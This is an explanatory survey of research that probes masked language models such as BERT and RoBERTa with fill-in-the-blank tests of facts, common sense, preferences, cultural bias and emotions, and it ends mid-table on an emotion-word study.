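In 2019 BERT's results were impressive compared with other ways of extracting facts from text. A system trained to find relations in sentences got 33.8% on T-REx, hardly more than BERT, even though the researchers gave it sentences known to contain the facts and helped it match names. On the SQuAD probes, a question-answering system that could search Wikipedia got 37.5% of its first answers right, compared with 17.4% for BERT. The gap was smaller when ten guesses were allowed, with the right word among BERT's top ten 57.1% of the time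 and the search system's 63.5% of the time.

### Common sense written by the public

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday statements from the public. For each ConceptNet triple, Petroni and colleagues looked for an Open Mind sentence that contained both the subject and the object, picking one at random if there were several. They then hid the object and used the rest of the sentence as the probe. The ConceptNet probes therefore vary in wording even within a relation.

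The paper shows the larger BERT's guesses for ten randomly picked ConceptNet probes. Six of them are below:

| Relation | Probe | Answer key | Top three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapableOf | Ravens can [MASK]. | fly | fly, fight, kill |
| HasA | Birds have [MASK]. | feathers | wings, nests, feathers |
| UsedFor | A pond is for [MASK]. | fish | swimming, fishing, bathing |
| HasPrerequisite | Typing requires [MASK]. | speed | patience, precision, registration |
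| CausesDesire | Joke would make you want to [MASK]. | laugh | cry, die, laugh |
| MotivatedByGoal | You would celebrate because you are [MASK]. | alive | happy, human, alive |

Of the ten top guesses, only "fly" matched the key. Some of the others were still sensible, since birds have wings, people swim in ponds, and "happy" is a more natural reason to celebrate than "alive". The expected word was among the top five guesses in eight of the ten cases. Ten examples are too few to estimate how often the key rejects a sensible answer, but they suggest that the P@1 of 19.2% counts many such answers as errors.

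In other items, the sentence doesn't express the relation at all. Hugging Face's *lama primed negated*, a selection of LAMA items with added variants, includes "Surprise is [MASK] shock.", with the expected answer "like" and the label MotivatedByGoal. "Eel is [MASK] snake.", with the answer "water", is supposed to test where eels live. Such items can arise because the selection method only required the subject and object to appear in the same sentence. A model's failure to predict "water" here doesn't show that it lacks knowledge about eels.

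Some of the listed facts are opinions. The expected answer to "Chocolate tastes [MASK]." is "good", and to "Racing is [MASK]." it is "fun". If BERT gives these answers, it has matched what a member of the public wrote, which is closer to a common preference than to a fact.

### Probes about what people want

Several ConceptNet relations are about desires. Shen and Kejriwal (2020) list their definitions in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*. Desires means that a conscious being typically wants something, and the subject is often "person". CausesDesire means that one thing makes someone want another, and MotivatedByGoal means that someone does something because they want a certain result. ConceptNet also has NotDesires, for things that people or animals don't want.

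At least three of these relations, CausesDesire, MotivatedByGoal and Desires, are among LAMA's 16. The probes about jokes and celebrating in the table above come from the first two. In the Hugging Face selection, Desires includes "Child wants [MASK]." with the answer "love", so "toys" and "attention" would count as wrong. It also includes "Dogs can [MASK] soundly." with the answer "sleep", although that sentence describes an ability.

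Petroni and colleagues published only an average over the 16 relations, so LAMA's scores don't show how BERT did on desires. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022) reported separate figures in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, using a different test based on ConceptNet. They wrote several templates per relation, such as "[subject] wants [object]" and "[subject] likes to [object]", and used OpenAI's first GPT, a causal language model, to choose the most natural-sounding sentence for each triple.

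They calculated the percentage of all listed answers that appeared among a model's top guesses. If a probe has four listed answers and the model's first guess is one of them, it gets 25% for that guess. For the larger BERT, the results were:

| Relation | Probes | Listed answers per probe | In top 1 (%) | In top 10 (%) | In top 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 196 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 18.9 | 34.0 |
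| NotDesires | 70 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 25.1 |
| MotivatedByGoal | 593 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 |
| MadeOf | 303 | 1.2 | 19.7 | 51.0 | 74.6 |

BERT's top hundred guesses missed about two-thirds of the things that ConceptNet lists as desires. The larger RoBERTa did about as well on Desires, with 19.4% in the top ten. With so few probes, the gap between Desires and NotDesires could easily be chance.

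The very low scores for MotivatedByGoal may come partly from the templates, which seem to swap the action and the goal. In ConceptNet, the subject is the action and the object is the result the person wants. One template is "You would [object] because you want to [subject]." For someone who exercises to get healthy, this gives "You would [MASK] because you want to exercise.", where "healthy" doesn't fit the grammar.

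Results for MadeOf, the relation for materials, look far better, but Kwon and colleagues found that the smaller BERT relied on stock answers. "Wood", "metal" and "glass" ranked high for more than 70% of a sample of 100 subjects, and "wood" was the top answer for what butter is made of. These answers score well because many things are made of wood, metal or glass, whereas desires vary too much for a few stock answers to cover. The difference between the two relations is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned more about materials than about what people want.

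*Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, an earlier version of the study from 2019, also tested CausesDesire, on which the larger BERT scored 14.0% for its top ten guesses and 52.1% for its top hundred. This version's scores for the other desire relations differ a lot from those in the table, so CausesDesire can't be added as another row.

Kwon and colleagues then trained BERT on some of the ConceptNet triples and tested it on the rest. The top-hundred score, averaged over all relations, rose from around 40% to over 70%. BERT may therefore have scored lower at first partly because it hadn't been trained on the sort of answer ConceptNet lists. But the extra training may also have taught it new facts.

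### How many legs a bird has

Number questions avoid most of the problem of alternative answers, because usually only one number is correct, as with the two legs a bird normally has. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Birds have four legs?!*, built a dataset called NumerSense from such sentences. They again took sentences containing a number word from Open Mind Common Sense, and removed those that were false, badly written or not about common sense. Several graduate students checked the rest, and the dataset kept only the 1,131 statements that all of them accepted.

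A typical probe is "A bird usually has [MASK] legs." The twelve candidate words are the numbers from "zero" to "ten" and "no", as in "There are no princes in the United States." Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested whether small changes affect the answer by adding variants with an extra adjective. When they inserted "round" into a sentence about wheels, BERT changed its answer from "four" to "two". The variants bring the test to 3,145 probes, and another 10,492 sentences are for fine-tuning.

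The percentages of correct first guesses were:

| Model | Original 1,131 probes | All 3,145 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 32.0 | 25.2 |
| Larger BERT | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 36.0 | 28.4 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 45.9 | 35.7 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| Larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 47.5 |
| People without Wikipedia | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| People with Wikipedia | 96.3 | 93.7 |

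In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues report 54% for the best model and 96% for people. The people who scored 96% could look things up on Wikipedia, which the models could not. Without Wikipedia, people scored 89.7%, still far above every model. Both human figures come from 300 sampled probes, each answered by three people, with the majority answer counted.

The larger BERT predicted that birds have four legs, and Lin and colleagues tested how much this answer depended on the word "bird". They put 1,000 random words into "a [x] usually has [MASK] legs" and averaged the probabilities, which came to 39.3% for "four", 18.3% for "two" and 10.1% for "three". BERT therefore tended to favour "four" before "legs" regardless of the subject. RoBERTa also favoured "four", but less strongly, with 20.8% against 9.0% for "two".

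This is the same weakness as answering "wood" for butter, but it is easier to diagnose here because the right answer is not in dispute. Correct answers can also hide it, since a model that always says "four" is scored as correct when the probe asks about dogs. Comparing the probability of "two" for "bird" with its average over random subjects would be more informative than the NumerSense score, which doesn't measure whether "bird" makes "two" more likely when "four" remains the top answer.

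### Dishes and their ingredients

Zhou and colleagues' food study is the closest of these tests to the question of favourite foods. Their dataset, FmLAMA, takes dishes, countries of origin and ingredients from Wikidata. It has 33,600 entries from 128 countries in 250 languages and lists about two ingredients per entry. The researchers left out dishes with more than one country of origin.

The query had five versions, such as "[X] is a dish made with [Y]", in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Hebrew. The main English test used 1,549 dishes from 14 countries. The models included BERT and a multilingual BERT, three larger causal language models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2), and T5 and its multilingual version, which read a whole text and then generate an output. The two T5 models scored lowest.

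Zhou and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which rewards a model for putting all of a dish's listed ingredients near the top. For one dish with n listed ingredients, the formula is:

AP = (1/n) Σ P@k, where the sum runs over the ranks k at which a listed ingredient appears.

If a dish has two listed ingredients and the model ranks them first and fourth, P@1 is 1 and P@4 is 0.5, because two of the top four guesses are on the list. The dish scores 0.75, the average of the two. The final score is the average over all dishes.

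As in LAMA, there is a simple baseline. It gives the ten most common ingredients for every dish, whatever the dish is. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Country of origin | Dishes | Baseline | Smaller BERT | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285 | 11.1 | 20.0 | 36.6 |
| India | 132 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 37.6 |
| China | 97 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 30.4 |
| Italy | 215 | 18.1 | 8.1 | 29.6 |
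| Greece | 21 | 15.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 |
| Russia | 27 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| All 14 countries | 1,549 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 31.0 |

On average, the smaller, larger and multilingual versions of BERT all did slightly worse than a baseline that repeated the same ten ingredients. Llama 3 had the best result, scoring more than twice as high as the baseline. It dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

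#### Where the cultural bias appears

BERT did best on American dishes. Predictable ingredients don't explain this, because the fixed-list baseline did worse on American dishes than on Italian ones, while BERT did more than twice as well on the American ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models favour food knowledge common in the United States. They also note that scores for India, where English is an official language, were usually near the top.

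Language can't be the whole explanation, because BERT scored higher on Chinese dishes (15.1%) than on British ones (12.5%). Llama 3's scores varied less between countries than BERT's did, relative to each model's average, but its score on Russian dishes was still far below the others. The Russian and Greek figures are rough because they are based on only 27 and 21 dishes.

The wording of the query also affected the scores. Adding the country, as in "In Italy, [X] is a dish made with [Y]", improved them. Llama 3 scored higher with English queries than with queries in the other five languages for every country, including China. When the researchers put the dish's name in a different language from the rest of the sentence, the language of the sentence affected the scores more than the language of the name. A low score for Chinese food in a Chinese query may therefore reflect trouble with the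 query rather than a lack of knowledge about the food.

Some errors suggest that a model had learned something about a cuisine but not about the dish. "Pasta" made up 47% of Llama 3's wrong ingredients for Italian dishes, and "butter" made up 45% of those for French dishes. These are better guesses than coffee as an ingredient of mapo tofu, a Chinese dish, but all three count as wrong under the answer key.

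### Blanks with several right answers

The answer key is sometimes flawed. Wikidata's entry for soy sauce chicken lists chicken but not soy sauce, so a model that names soy sauce gets no credit. For frico, an Italian dish, the listed ingredient is "cheese", and Zhou and colleagues point out that a more specific cheese could also be right. In LAMA, the larger BERT's top answer for "English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]." was "dogs", which doesn't match the key's "dog".

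A more complete answer key would fix some of these cases but not all, because some probes have more good answers than anyone could list. Hugging Face's dataset description *LAMA* includes the ConceptNet probe "One of the things you do when you are alive is [MASK]." The expected answer is "think", but "breathe", "eat" and "sleep" are just as good.

As a partial remedy, Petroni and colleagues removed a subject's other known objects from the ranking before checking the one they were testing. For example, the expected answer to a probe about Kenya's diplomatic relations is "Uganda", but the larger BERT ranked "India" first. If the data also list India, removing it moves Uganda up to first place. If they don't, India stays first and the model's true answer is counted as an error.

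Zhou and colleagues tried two other remedies. One gives partial credit for a guess whose word vector is close to a listed ingredient's. This rewards near-synonyms, but two ingredients can have similar vectors without being interchangeable in a recipe.

For the other remedy, Zhou and colleagues recruited three judges per country who were familiar with its food. The judges accepted a guess by Llama 3 if it was on the list, could replace something on the list, or was a traditional ingredient missing from the list. They accepted about 70% of the guesses for American dishes, 69% for Chinese dishes and 45% for Russian ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable with mean average precision, which also depends on the order of the guesses, but they show that many answers outside the key were reasonable.

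Judges also bring in their own opinions about what belongs in a dish. Agreement among them was moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Each country had different judges, so part of the gap between American and Russian food could come from one group being stricter than the other.

The same problem affects desires even more. For the subject "person", ConceptNet lists "pregnant" as an answer under both Desires and NotDesires. Both entries are reasonable, since some people want to be pregnant and others don't. But a model that answers "pregnant" is counted as correct under either relation, so a correct answer doesn't show what people usually want.

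For "My favourite food is [MASK].", a survey of people is a better standard than a list of correct answers. "Pizza" is true for some speakers and false for others, and the sentence doesn't identify the speaker. Completing the list doesn't help, because accepting every food that is somebody's favourite would make nearly any food correct. A database could record one person's favourite food, but a probe about that person would test a biographical fact.

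## Preferences and shared assumptions compared with people's answers

When a blank has no single right answer, researchers can compare the model's answers with people's. Psychologists had already collected suitable data for everyday concepts by asking people to list what they know about things like bears, ladders and cakes.

### Guessing a bear from its fur

Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, used such lists to test whether BERT and RoBERTa had learned what people take for granted. Someone who mentions a bear doesn't have to add that it has claws, because the listener assumes it. These assumptions needn't be strictly true. "Countries have presidents" is one, although some countries have none.

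The lists cover 638 concepts, with about 34 properties each, and record how many people named each property. Weir and colleagues turned them into probes that add one property at a time, starting with the one most people had named. "A [MASK] has fur." grows into "A [MASK] has fur, is big, and has claws.", and so on up to ten properties. They did this for 266 concepts, which gave 2,660 probes. They left out concepts whose names start with a vowel sound, because "a" before the blank makes the model less likely to predict words like "insect".

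For the first of these bear probes, the larger RoBERTa's top guesses were "dog", "cat" and "fox". When the sentence also mentioned size and claws, "bear" ranked second, behind "cat". It ranked first when the sentence included five more clues, among them "is brown" and "lives in woods".

The main score was the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/rank_i, where rank_i is the position of the expected word for concept i.

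A word ranked first scores 1, a word ranked second 0.5 and a word ranked fifth 0.2. With ten clues, the four models (two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa) scored between 0.5 and 0.85. The larger RoBERTa scored 0.23 with one clue, but with four clues it did better than any of the others did with ten.

Properties that many people had named were more useful clues than those only a few had named. Visual properties such as fur helped less than facts about what an animal eats or where it lives, but the average perceptual property fits about twice as many concepts, so it narrows the choice less.

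The probes for "cake" start with a clue about preference, "A [MASK] is tasty." The larger BERT model guessed "bite", "meal" and "duck", and the larger RoBERTa model guessed "lot", "steak" and "meal". Both models ranked "cake" first after ten clues, which included icing and special occasions.

#### Asking for the properties instead

Weir and colleagues also reversed the task and asked the models for properties, as the psychologists had asked people. When asked what a bear has, 27 people wrote "fur", 15 "claws" and 11 "teeth". For the prompt "Everyone knows that a bear has [MASK].", the larger RoBERTa gave "teeth" a probability of 0.36, "claws" 0.18 and "eyes" 0.05, and "fur" was not in its top five answers.

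The models were much worse at ranking properties by how popular they were with people. Weir and colleagues took the properties that people had named and compared their order of popularity with the model's ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the larger RoBERTa scored between 0.11 and 0.39, depending on the type of property.

Part of the gap comes from the task. People tend to list what sets a thing apart, so they write that a cow moos but rarely that it has a heart. They don't mention that a dog is larger than a pencil, although they would agree that it is. A blank can't tell a model to list distinguishing features, so the probes included the phrase "Everyone knows that" to try to make up for this. Without the phrase, the larger RoBERTa's mean average precision on "has" probes fell by nearly 0.3, from 0.32. Both BERT models also answered "wood" for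 nearly everything when the probe asked for a material, as the smaller BERT did for butter in the ConceptNet test.

These models were therefore better at recognising a concept from what people say about it than at predicting what people would say first, which is the skill needed to complete "My favourite food is [MASK]."

### Being happy and wanting to be happy

A preference involves a relationship between a person and a thing, which word associations can't express. Older methods measure these associations by giving each word one fixed vector and calculating how similar two vectors are. Bao gives the example of "I am happy" and "I want to be happy". Both sentences contain "I" and "happy", so a high similarity between those words' vectors could come from people who are happy or from people who wish they were.

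A probe can distinguish being something from wanting to be it. The prompts "I am [MASK]." and "I want to be [MASK]." produce separate sets of probabilities, and a contrast score would show which words fit the second prompt better than the first. Bao uses this example only as an argument, and none of the paper's experiments tests a desire directly.

The paper reports 15 studies of the Fill-Mask Association Test, covering attitudes, stereotypes, beliefs about how society has changed, and facts about jobs and names. Each tests whether the method reproduces a finding from experiments with people or from other kinds of text analysis. Bao ran every probe on 12 models from the BERT family, including RoBERTa, several smaller versions and two models trained on tweets.

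Four of the studies are below:

| Study | Example probe | Words compared | Result | Reliability of one model | Reliability of the 12-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and gender | The [MASK] works as a nurse. | man, woman | r = 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Flowers and insects | I [MASK] rose. | like, dislike | d = 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Instruments and weapons | I [MASK] piano. | like, dislike | d = 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
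| Career and family | Most [MASK] prioritize career goals. | men, women | d = 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The correlation r is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together perfectly. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary.

#### How far the models agree

To measure reliability, Bao treated the models as raters who each score the same sentences. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has:

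reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For jobs, a single model had a reliability of only 0.28. With 12 models, the formula gives 3.36 / 4.08, or 0.82. Bao therefore recommends using several models, and a result from BERT alone deserves less trust than the averages suggest.

Averaging across models removes errors that differ between them but keeps the ones they share. Nine of the 12 models were trained on Wikipedia and the same collection of unpublished books, so they may well share some errors, and agreement between the models doesn't show that they are right about people.

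Different wordings also gave similar results. Bao used four templates for jobs, and their internal consistency was between 0.80 and 0.98 for each model, where 1 is the maximum.

#### Jobs

For each of 50 occupations, Bao subtracted the log-probability of the female word from that of the male word. Averaged over models and templates, this difference had a correlation of 0.74 with the percentage of men in those jobs in American labour statistics for 2021. Results for single models and templates ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. RoBERTa, the most accurate single model, scored 0.80 with all four templates, which was better than the average of all 12.

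Fixed word vectors did better still, with a correlation of 0.89, so a full sentence gave no advantage for a plain association between a job and a gender. On 3,644 first names, the two methods were about equal, at 0.78 for the probes and 0.77 for the vectors. When Bao combined them to predict how male a name is, the probes contributed more unique information than the vectors did.

#### Flowers and insects

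Full sentences should matter more for attitudes. Bao put the names of 25 flowers and 25 insects into sentences such as "I [MASK] rose." and "Most people [MASK] rose.", and compared "like" with "dislike" in the blank. Flowers scored higher than insects on liking, with an effect size of 0.37. When Bao replaced the verbs with "notice" and "ignore", the difference shrank to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Instruments and weapons showed the same pattern, with effect sizes of 0.43 for liking and −0.02 for noticing.

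Bao concludes that the models represent how a person relates to a thing, not just which words occur together. But a general link between flowers and pleasant words is a simpler explanation that could produce the same flower results, since "like" and "dislike" differ more in pleasantness than "notice" and "ignore" do.

The results for names are harder to explain by pleasantness alone. The models favoured European-American names over African-American ones for liking (0.50), but the difference reversed for noticing (−0.60). If only pleasantness mattered, changing the verbs should weaken the difference, not reverse it.

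Bao kept the words in the blank the same but changed the relationship, comparing men and women in sentences saying that most of them "are interested in" or "are good at" mathematics, with the arts as the contrast. The effect was 0.48 for interest and 0.39 for talent, which was not a significant difference. Writers may hold both stereotypes about equally, or the models' predictions may have depended mostly on the words for gender and mathematics and little on the phrase between them. Being interested in something is close to wanting it, so this result leaves some doubt about how well such probes separate desires from other associations.

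#### Career and family

The gender stereotype about careers had the largest d value in the table. Bao tested nine pairs of phrases, such as leading teams and raising children, and all nine linked men with work and women with family. The effects ranged from 0.81 to 1.32.

The effect size of 1.02 for careers can't be compared directly with the 0.37 for flowers, because Bao divided by a theoretical standard deviation in the career study and by the observed one in the flower study. Nor can the 0.37 be compared directly with the effect size of 1.35 for people's preference for flowers in the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. The figure for people depends on how much they differ from each other, while Bao's depends on how much the scores for flowers and insects differ.

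All these effects were already well known, and Bao did not preregister the analyses. Bao acknowledges that researchers have a lot of freedom in wording a probe. The studies show that the method can recover known differences between groups, but not that it can discover new ones.

### Purchases, names and brands

Google PAIR compared purchases in American states using paired sentences. A notebook by dzlab (2022) does the same kind of comparison for New York and Texas, with a probe that begins "in New York, they like to buy". It plots each word's probability in one state against its probability in the other, on logarithmic axes. Words on the diagonal are equally likely in both states, and the further a word is from the diagonal, the larger its contrast score. The plot only includes words that are among the top predictions for both states, so it can leave out the most distinctive purchases.

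Some of Google PAIR's other probes are easier to verify than the ones about purchases. BERT predicted that people named Elsie are older than people named Lauren, which is true. It also linked the name Jim to more typically masculine jobs than the name Jane, and women do hold a higher share of the jobs it linked to feminine names.

BERT's predictions about the past were less accurate. Google PAIR compared how likely BERT was to fill in "he" or "she" for a range of jobs, in sentences that began with a year from 1908 to 2018. The difference shrank over time, which matched the general trend, but it shrank by about the same amount for every job. In reality, some jobs changed far more than others, and accounting went from mostly men to mostly women.

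Bao found a similar trend by replacing the year with a blank, as in "Most women took a job in the year [MASK]." Relative to the same sentence about men, later years became more likely for women over the twentieth century, but not over the nineteenth. Bao interprets this trend as reflecting what recent writers believe about the past, because the models learned mostly from modern text. The result depends on averaging across models, since a single model's reliability was only 0.15.

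Brands are closer to food, since people have opinions about them and companies survey those opinions. Srivastava, Pilli and colleagues (2021), in *What BERTs and GPTs know about your brand?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, two smaller related models and BART, which reads a damaged text and generates a repaired one. In one experiment they hid the adjective in statements about adverts, such as "I should buy Converse shoes because they are stylish." BERT's top five guesses included the original adjective 51% of the time, and RoBERTa's did 58% of the time.

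These scores may have little to do with the brands. The verb "play" in "I should play Nintendo because it is [MASK]." already suggests "fun". Srivastava and colleagues replaced some of the surrounding words with nonsense, which lowered BERT's score to 47% and RoBERTa's to 51%. Hiding the brand would be a better check, because it would show how often the model predicts the right adjective without it.

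They also compared the models with survey data on how consumers see American brands, and concluded that the brand images in the models matched neither consumers' views nor the companies' intentions. Part of this comparison used the models' internal vectors instead of blanks. For Adidas, whose official image is "creator", BERT's vectors fitted that label and seven others equally well. The models could often restore a missing adjective in an advert, but this was poor evidence that they had learned what customers think.

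### Which respondents BERT resembles

People disagree about many preferences, so a model may resemble some people more than others. *What social attitudes about gender does BERT encode?* (Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson, 2023) compares the smaller BERT's choice of gendered words with people's choices in an earlier experiment to find out whom the model resembles. In that experiment, 301 native English speakers in the United States completed sentences such as "Sally is a ___ from Utah" with "firewoman", "fireman" or "firefighter", and answered a questionnaire about the roles of men and women. Watson and colleagues used the questionnaire answers to divide the participants into progressive, moderate and conservative groups of about equal size.

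"Firefighter" is two tokens in BERT's vocabulary, so a single blank would not work. Watson and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability indirectly:

P(word | context) = P(context | word) × P(word) / Σ P(context | v) × P(v), where the sum runs over the available options v.

The estimate of P(context | word) is the product of BERT's probabilities for the other words, each hidden in turn, as in the CrowS-Pairs score. P(word) is the number of times the word appears in text like BERT's training data, divided by the total for all the options.

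For jobs with three options, the table shows the average log probability that BERT gave to the word each respondent chose. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Respondents | Women's names | Men's names | All names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | −1.43 | −1.01 | −1.23 |
| Moderate | −1.33 | −0.75 | −1.05 |
| Conservative | −1.40 | −0.78 | −1.08 |

BERT's predictions were closest to the moderates' answers, with the conservatives' just behind, but they weren't very close to any group's. If the scores are natural logarithms, giving each of the three options the same probability would score −1.10. BERT did barely better than that for moderates and conservatives, and worse for progressives.

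It did especially badly on women's names, choosing words like "fireman" for Sally much more often than people in any of the groups did. This is partly because the formula multiplies by each word's frequency, and the masculine forms are more frequent.

Watson and colleagues also used 160 people's ratings of how natural "they" sounds in sentences like "My friend said they would be coming late to dinner." BERT's probabilities again matched some people's ratings better than others, with a correlation strength of 0.59 for people with low acceptance of nonbinary genders, 0.60 for those with medium acceptance and 0.43 for those with high acceptance.

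Both experiments suggest that BERT's usage is closer to that of people with more traditional views. This could happen without BERT having any views about gender if the books and encyclopedia articles it was trained on mostly use the older forms that those people still prefer.

### Arabic food and national values

The same question arises between cultures. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected 628 Arabic sentences from Twitter and replaced a food, drink, name or other culturally specific item in each with a blank. In 250 of them, the context calls for something Arab. In one, a person praises their own Arab cooking and continues "today I made [MASK]". The other 378 contain no such cue, as in "I ate [MASK] and it's worse than anything you can ever have".

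Naous and colleagues compiled lists of Arab and Western items to fill the blanks, and two native Arabic speakers helped sort them. They tested 16 models trained on Arabic text, including several Arabic versions of BERT, multilingual masked models, causal language models and chat models such as GPT-4. The models strongly favored Western items, even in sentences suited only to Arab ones. The beer in the paper's title refers to a similar failure, in which models suggested alcoholic drinks after a sentence that mentioned Islamic prayer.

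"Preference" here means that a model gives Western words higher probabilities. To find out why, Naous and colleagues trained very simple models, which only count short sequences of words, on six collections of Arabic text and tested these models on the same blanks. They conclude that the amount of Western content in Arabic text may be an important cause, and that Wikipedia may be a poor source of training text for models meant to reflect Arab culture.

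This supports the idea that a model's answer about a favourite food reflects its training text, and it shows why that answer can be wrong about people. Arabic Wikipedia can have many articles on Western dishes even if people in Cairo don't eat them. However, Naous and colleagues judged the answers by whether they suited the context and did not survey what Arabic speakers would choose.

For values, large international surveys already exist. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, turned questions from two of them into probes. One is the World Values Survey, and the other is a set of 24 questions by Geert Hofstede, who scores countries on dimensions such as individualism. A question about how important free time is became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is [MASK]." The score is:

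score = log p(important) − log p(unimportant)

The researchers translated the probes into 13 languages, each standing for one country, such as Turkish for Turkey and Bengali for Bangladesh. They ran the translated probes on three multilingual masked models and checked whether the models ranked the countries in the same order as the surveys. The models' scores differed between languages but matched the surveys only weakly. For individualism, one model gave Bangladesh 70, the highest score of the 13 countries, and Germany only 24, whereas Hofstede's scores put Germany far ahead of Bangladesh.

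The models may have learned something about national values despite the weak agreement. Languages and countries don't match exactly, and most of the translation was automatic. The score also includes an error that Bao's double contrast is designed to remove. If the word for "important" is unusually common in Turkish, Turkey will score high on every question that uses it. Subtracting the average for neutral statements in the same language would reduce this problem.

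*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) later used 237 of the World Values Survey probes to track how a model's values shift during fine-tuning. It describes its subject as descriptive ethics, the study of what people value rather than what is right. For that purpose, a model's answers are useful only to the extent that they match the survey.

### Matching everyone's answers at once

A stricter test is whether the model's probabilities match the share of people who give each answer. Peelle and colleagues had given each of 3,085 sentences to at least 100 people. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) compared those people's answers with predictions from RoBERTa and from two kinds of causal language model, GPT-2 and Pythia.

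For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", RoBERTa's top three predictions were "swarm", "bee" and "hive". These were also people's three most common answers, but people wrote "hive" most often. The smallest Pythia model's top prediction was "lot".

Over the whole set, the models gave people's answers far too little probability, and most were too low by several orders of magnitude. This could be partly because a model spreads some of its probability over tens of thousands of tokens that nobody wrote. Jacobs and colleagues therefore also looked at rankings in Pythia models. One about the size of GPT-2 ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time. For any sentence, its top 40 guesses included at most about ten of the answers people had given.

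They then removed every word that no person had written and compared only how the models and people ranked the rest. Even the largest Pythia model they tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, had a rank correlation with people below 0.5. Larger models did better, but the improvement slowed as size increased. These detailed ranking results come from causal models, so the evidence for masked models is limited to RoBERTa's low probabilities. All the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

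Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, reached a similar conclusion with different sentences. They took people's answers from the Provo Corpus, an existing dataset that covers 2,687 passage beginnings. For each one, about 40 people had supplied the next word. To compare people's answers with a model's, they used the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

Here p(w) is the share of people who gave word w, and q(w) is the model's share. The distance is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if they have no words in common. GPT-2 scored 0.64 on average. BLOOM, a causal model with 176 billion parameters, scored 0.61, and the chat model ChatGPT scored 0.76. When Ilia and Aziz split the people into two groups and compared them, the distance was 0.42, because small groups differ by chance. The models were therefore further from people than people were from each other, but the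 raw scores overstate the gap.

#### Why contrasts can still work

Jacobs and colleagues warn against using language models as stand-ins for people in cloze tests, while Bao argues that probes can partly replace surveys. Both sets of results can be correct because they measure different things. Suppose that 40% of older people and 20% of younger people name soup as their favourite food, and a model gives "soup" a probability of 0.004 in a sentence about an older speaker and 0.002 in one about a younger speaker. Both probabilities are a hundred times too low, but the contrast score is 0.69 for both the model and the people. Averaging over many foods and several models cancels some of the remaining errors.

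One of Bao's own checks shows the difference. For "I am [MASK].", Bao compared four nationalities and calculated each one's share of their combined probability:

| | American | British | Canadian | Australian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the BERT-type models | 48% | 25% | 15% | 12% |
| Share of the four countries' population | 72% | 14% | 8% | 6% |

The models get the order right, but their share is a third too low for Americans and twice what it should be for Australians.

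Comparing groups does not always work, however. Arora and colleagues compared whole countries and found only weak agreement with surveys. Bao had several advantages over them, including a single language, twelve models to average and well-documented stereotypes. A new comparison, such as the favourite foods of children and adults, would have fewer of these advantages and need a survey to confirm it.

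A single ranking of favourite foods has even less support. Ilia and Aziz found that GPT-2's predictions matched people's answers worst when those answers varied most, and few sentences allow more variation than "My favourite food is".

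## Fears and feelings tested with emotion words

A probe about emotions can test three things. The prompt "My dog died yesterday and I feel [MASK]." tests whether a model can identify what a described person feels. The prompt "Why are lawyers so [MASK]?" tests which emotions it links to a group of people. A question such as "What are you afraid of?" tests how a model responds when asked about its own feelings. Most published work covers the first two.

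No published study of masked language models seems to have used the most obvious test of fears, which is to have a model complete a sentence such as "The child is afraid of [MASK]." and compare its answers with a survey of children's fears. The closest studies hide the emotion word instead of the feared thing, so they can show whether a model can identify fear but not what it would predict people are afraid of.

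### Restoring a writer's own word

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) studied the emotions of people described in text, using EXPRESS, a dataset of about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people name their own emotions. The researchers started from a list of 271 emotion words and hid those that followed phrases like "I feel" or "I am". They would hide "angry" in "I have felt extremely angry", but not "sad" in "I feel he was sad", because the sadness is someone else's.

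The posts in EXPRESS average 259 words, and the hidden words cover 251 of the emotions on the list. The right answer is the word the writer chose, whereas in most earlier datasets other people read a short text and picked its emotion from fewer than 30 options.

Four of the 14 models were masked language models, which filled the blank directly: the smaller RoBERTa, Longformer (a similar model for longer texts), and a version of each with extra training on text about mental health. The other ten got instructions to name the missing emotion. Three of these were Flan-T5 models, and seven were causal models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4o.

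Some of the results are below. The last two columns give credit for near misses in ways explained after the table.

| Model | Exact word (%) | Same emotion vector (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller RoBERTa | 31.8 | 36.9 | 0.658 |
| RoBERTa with mental-health text | 31.3 | 36.6 | 0.654 |
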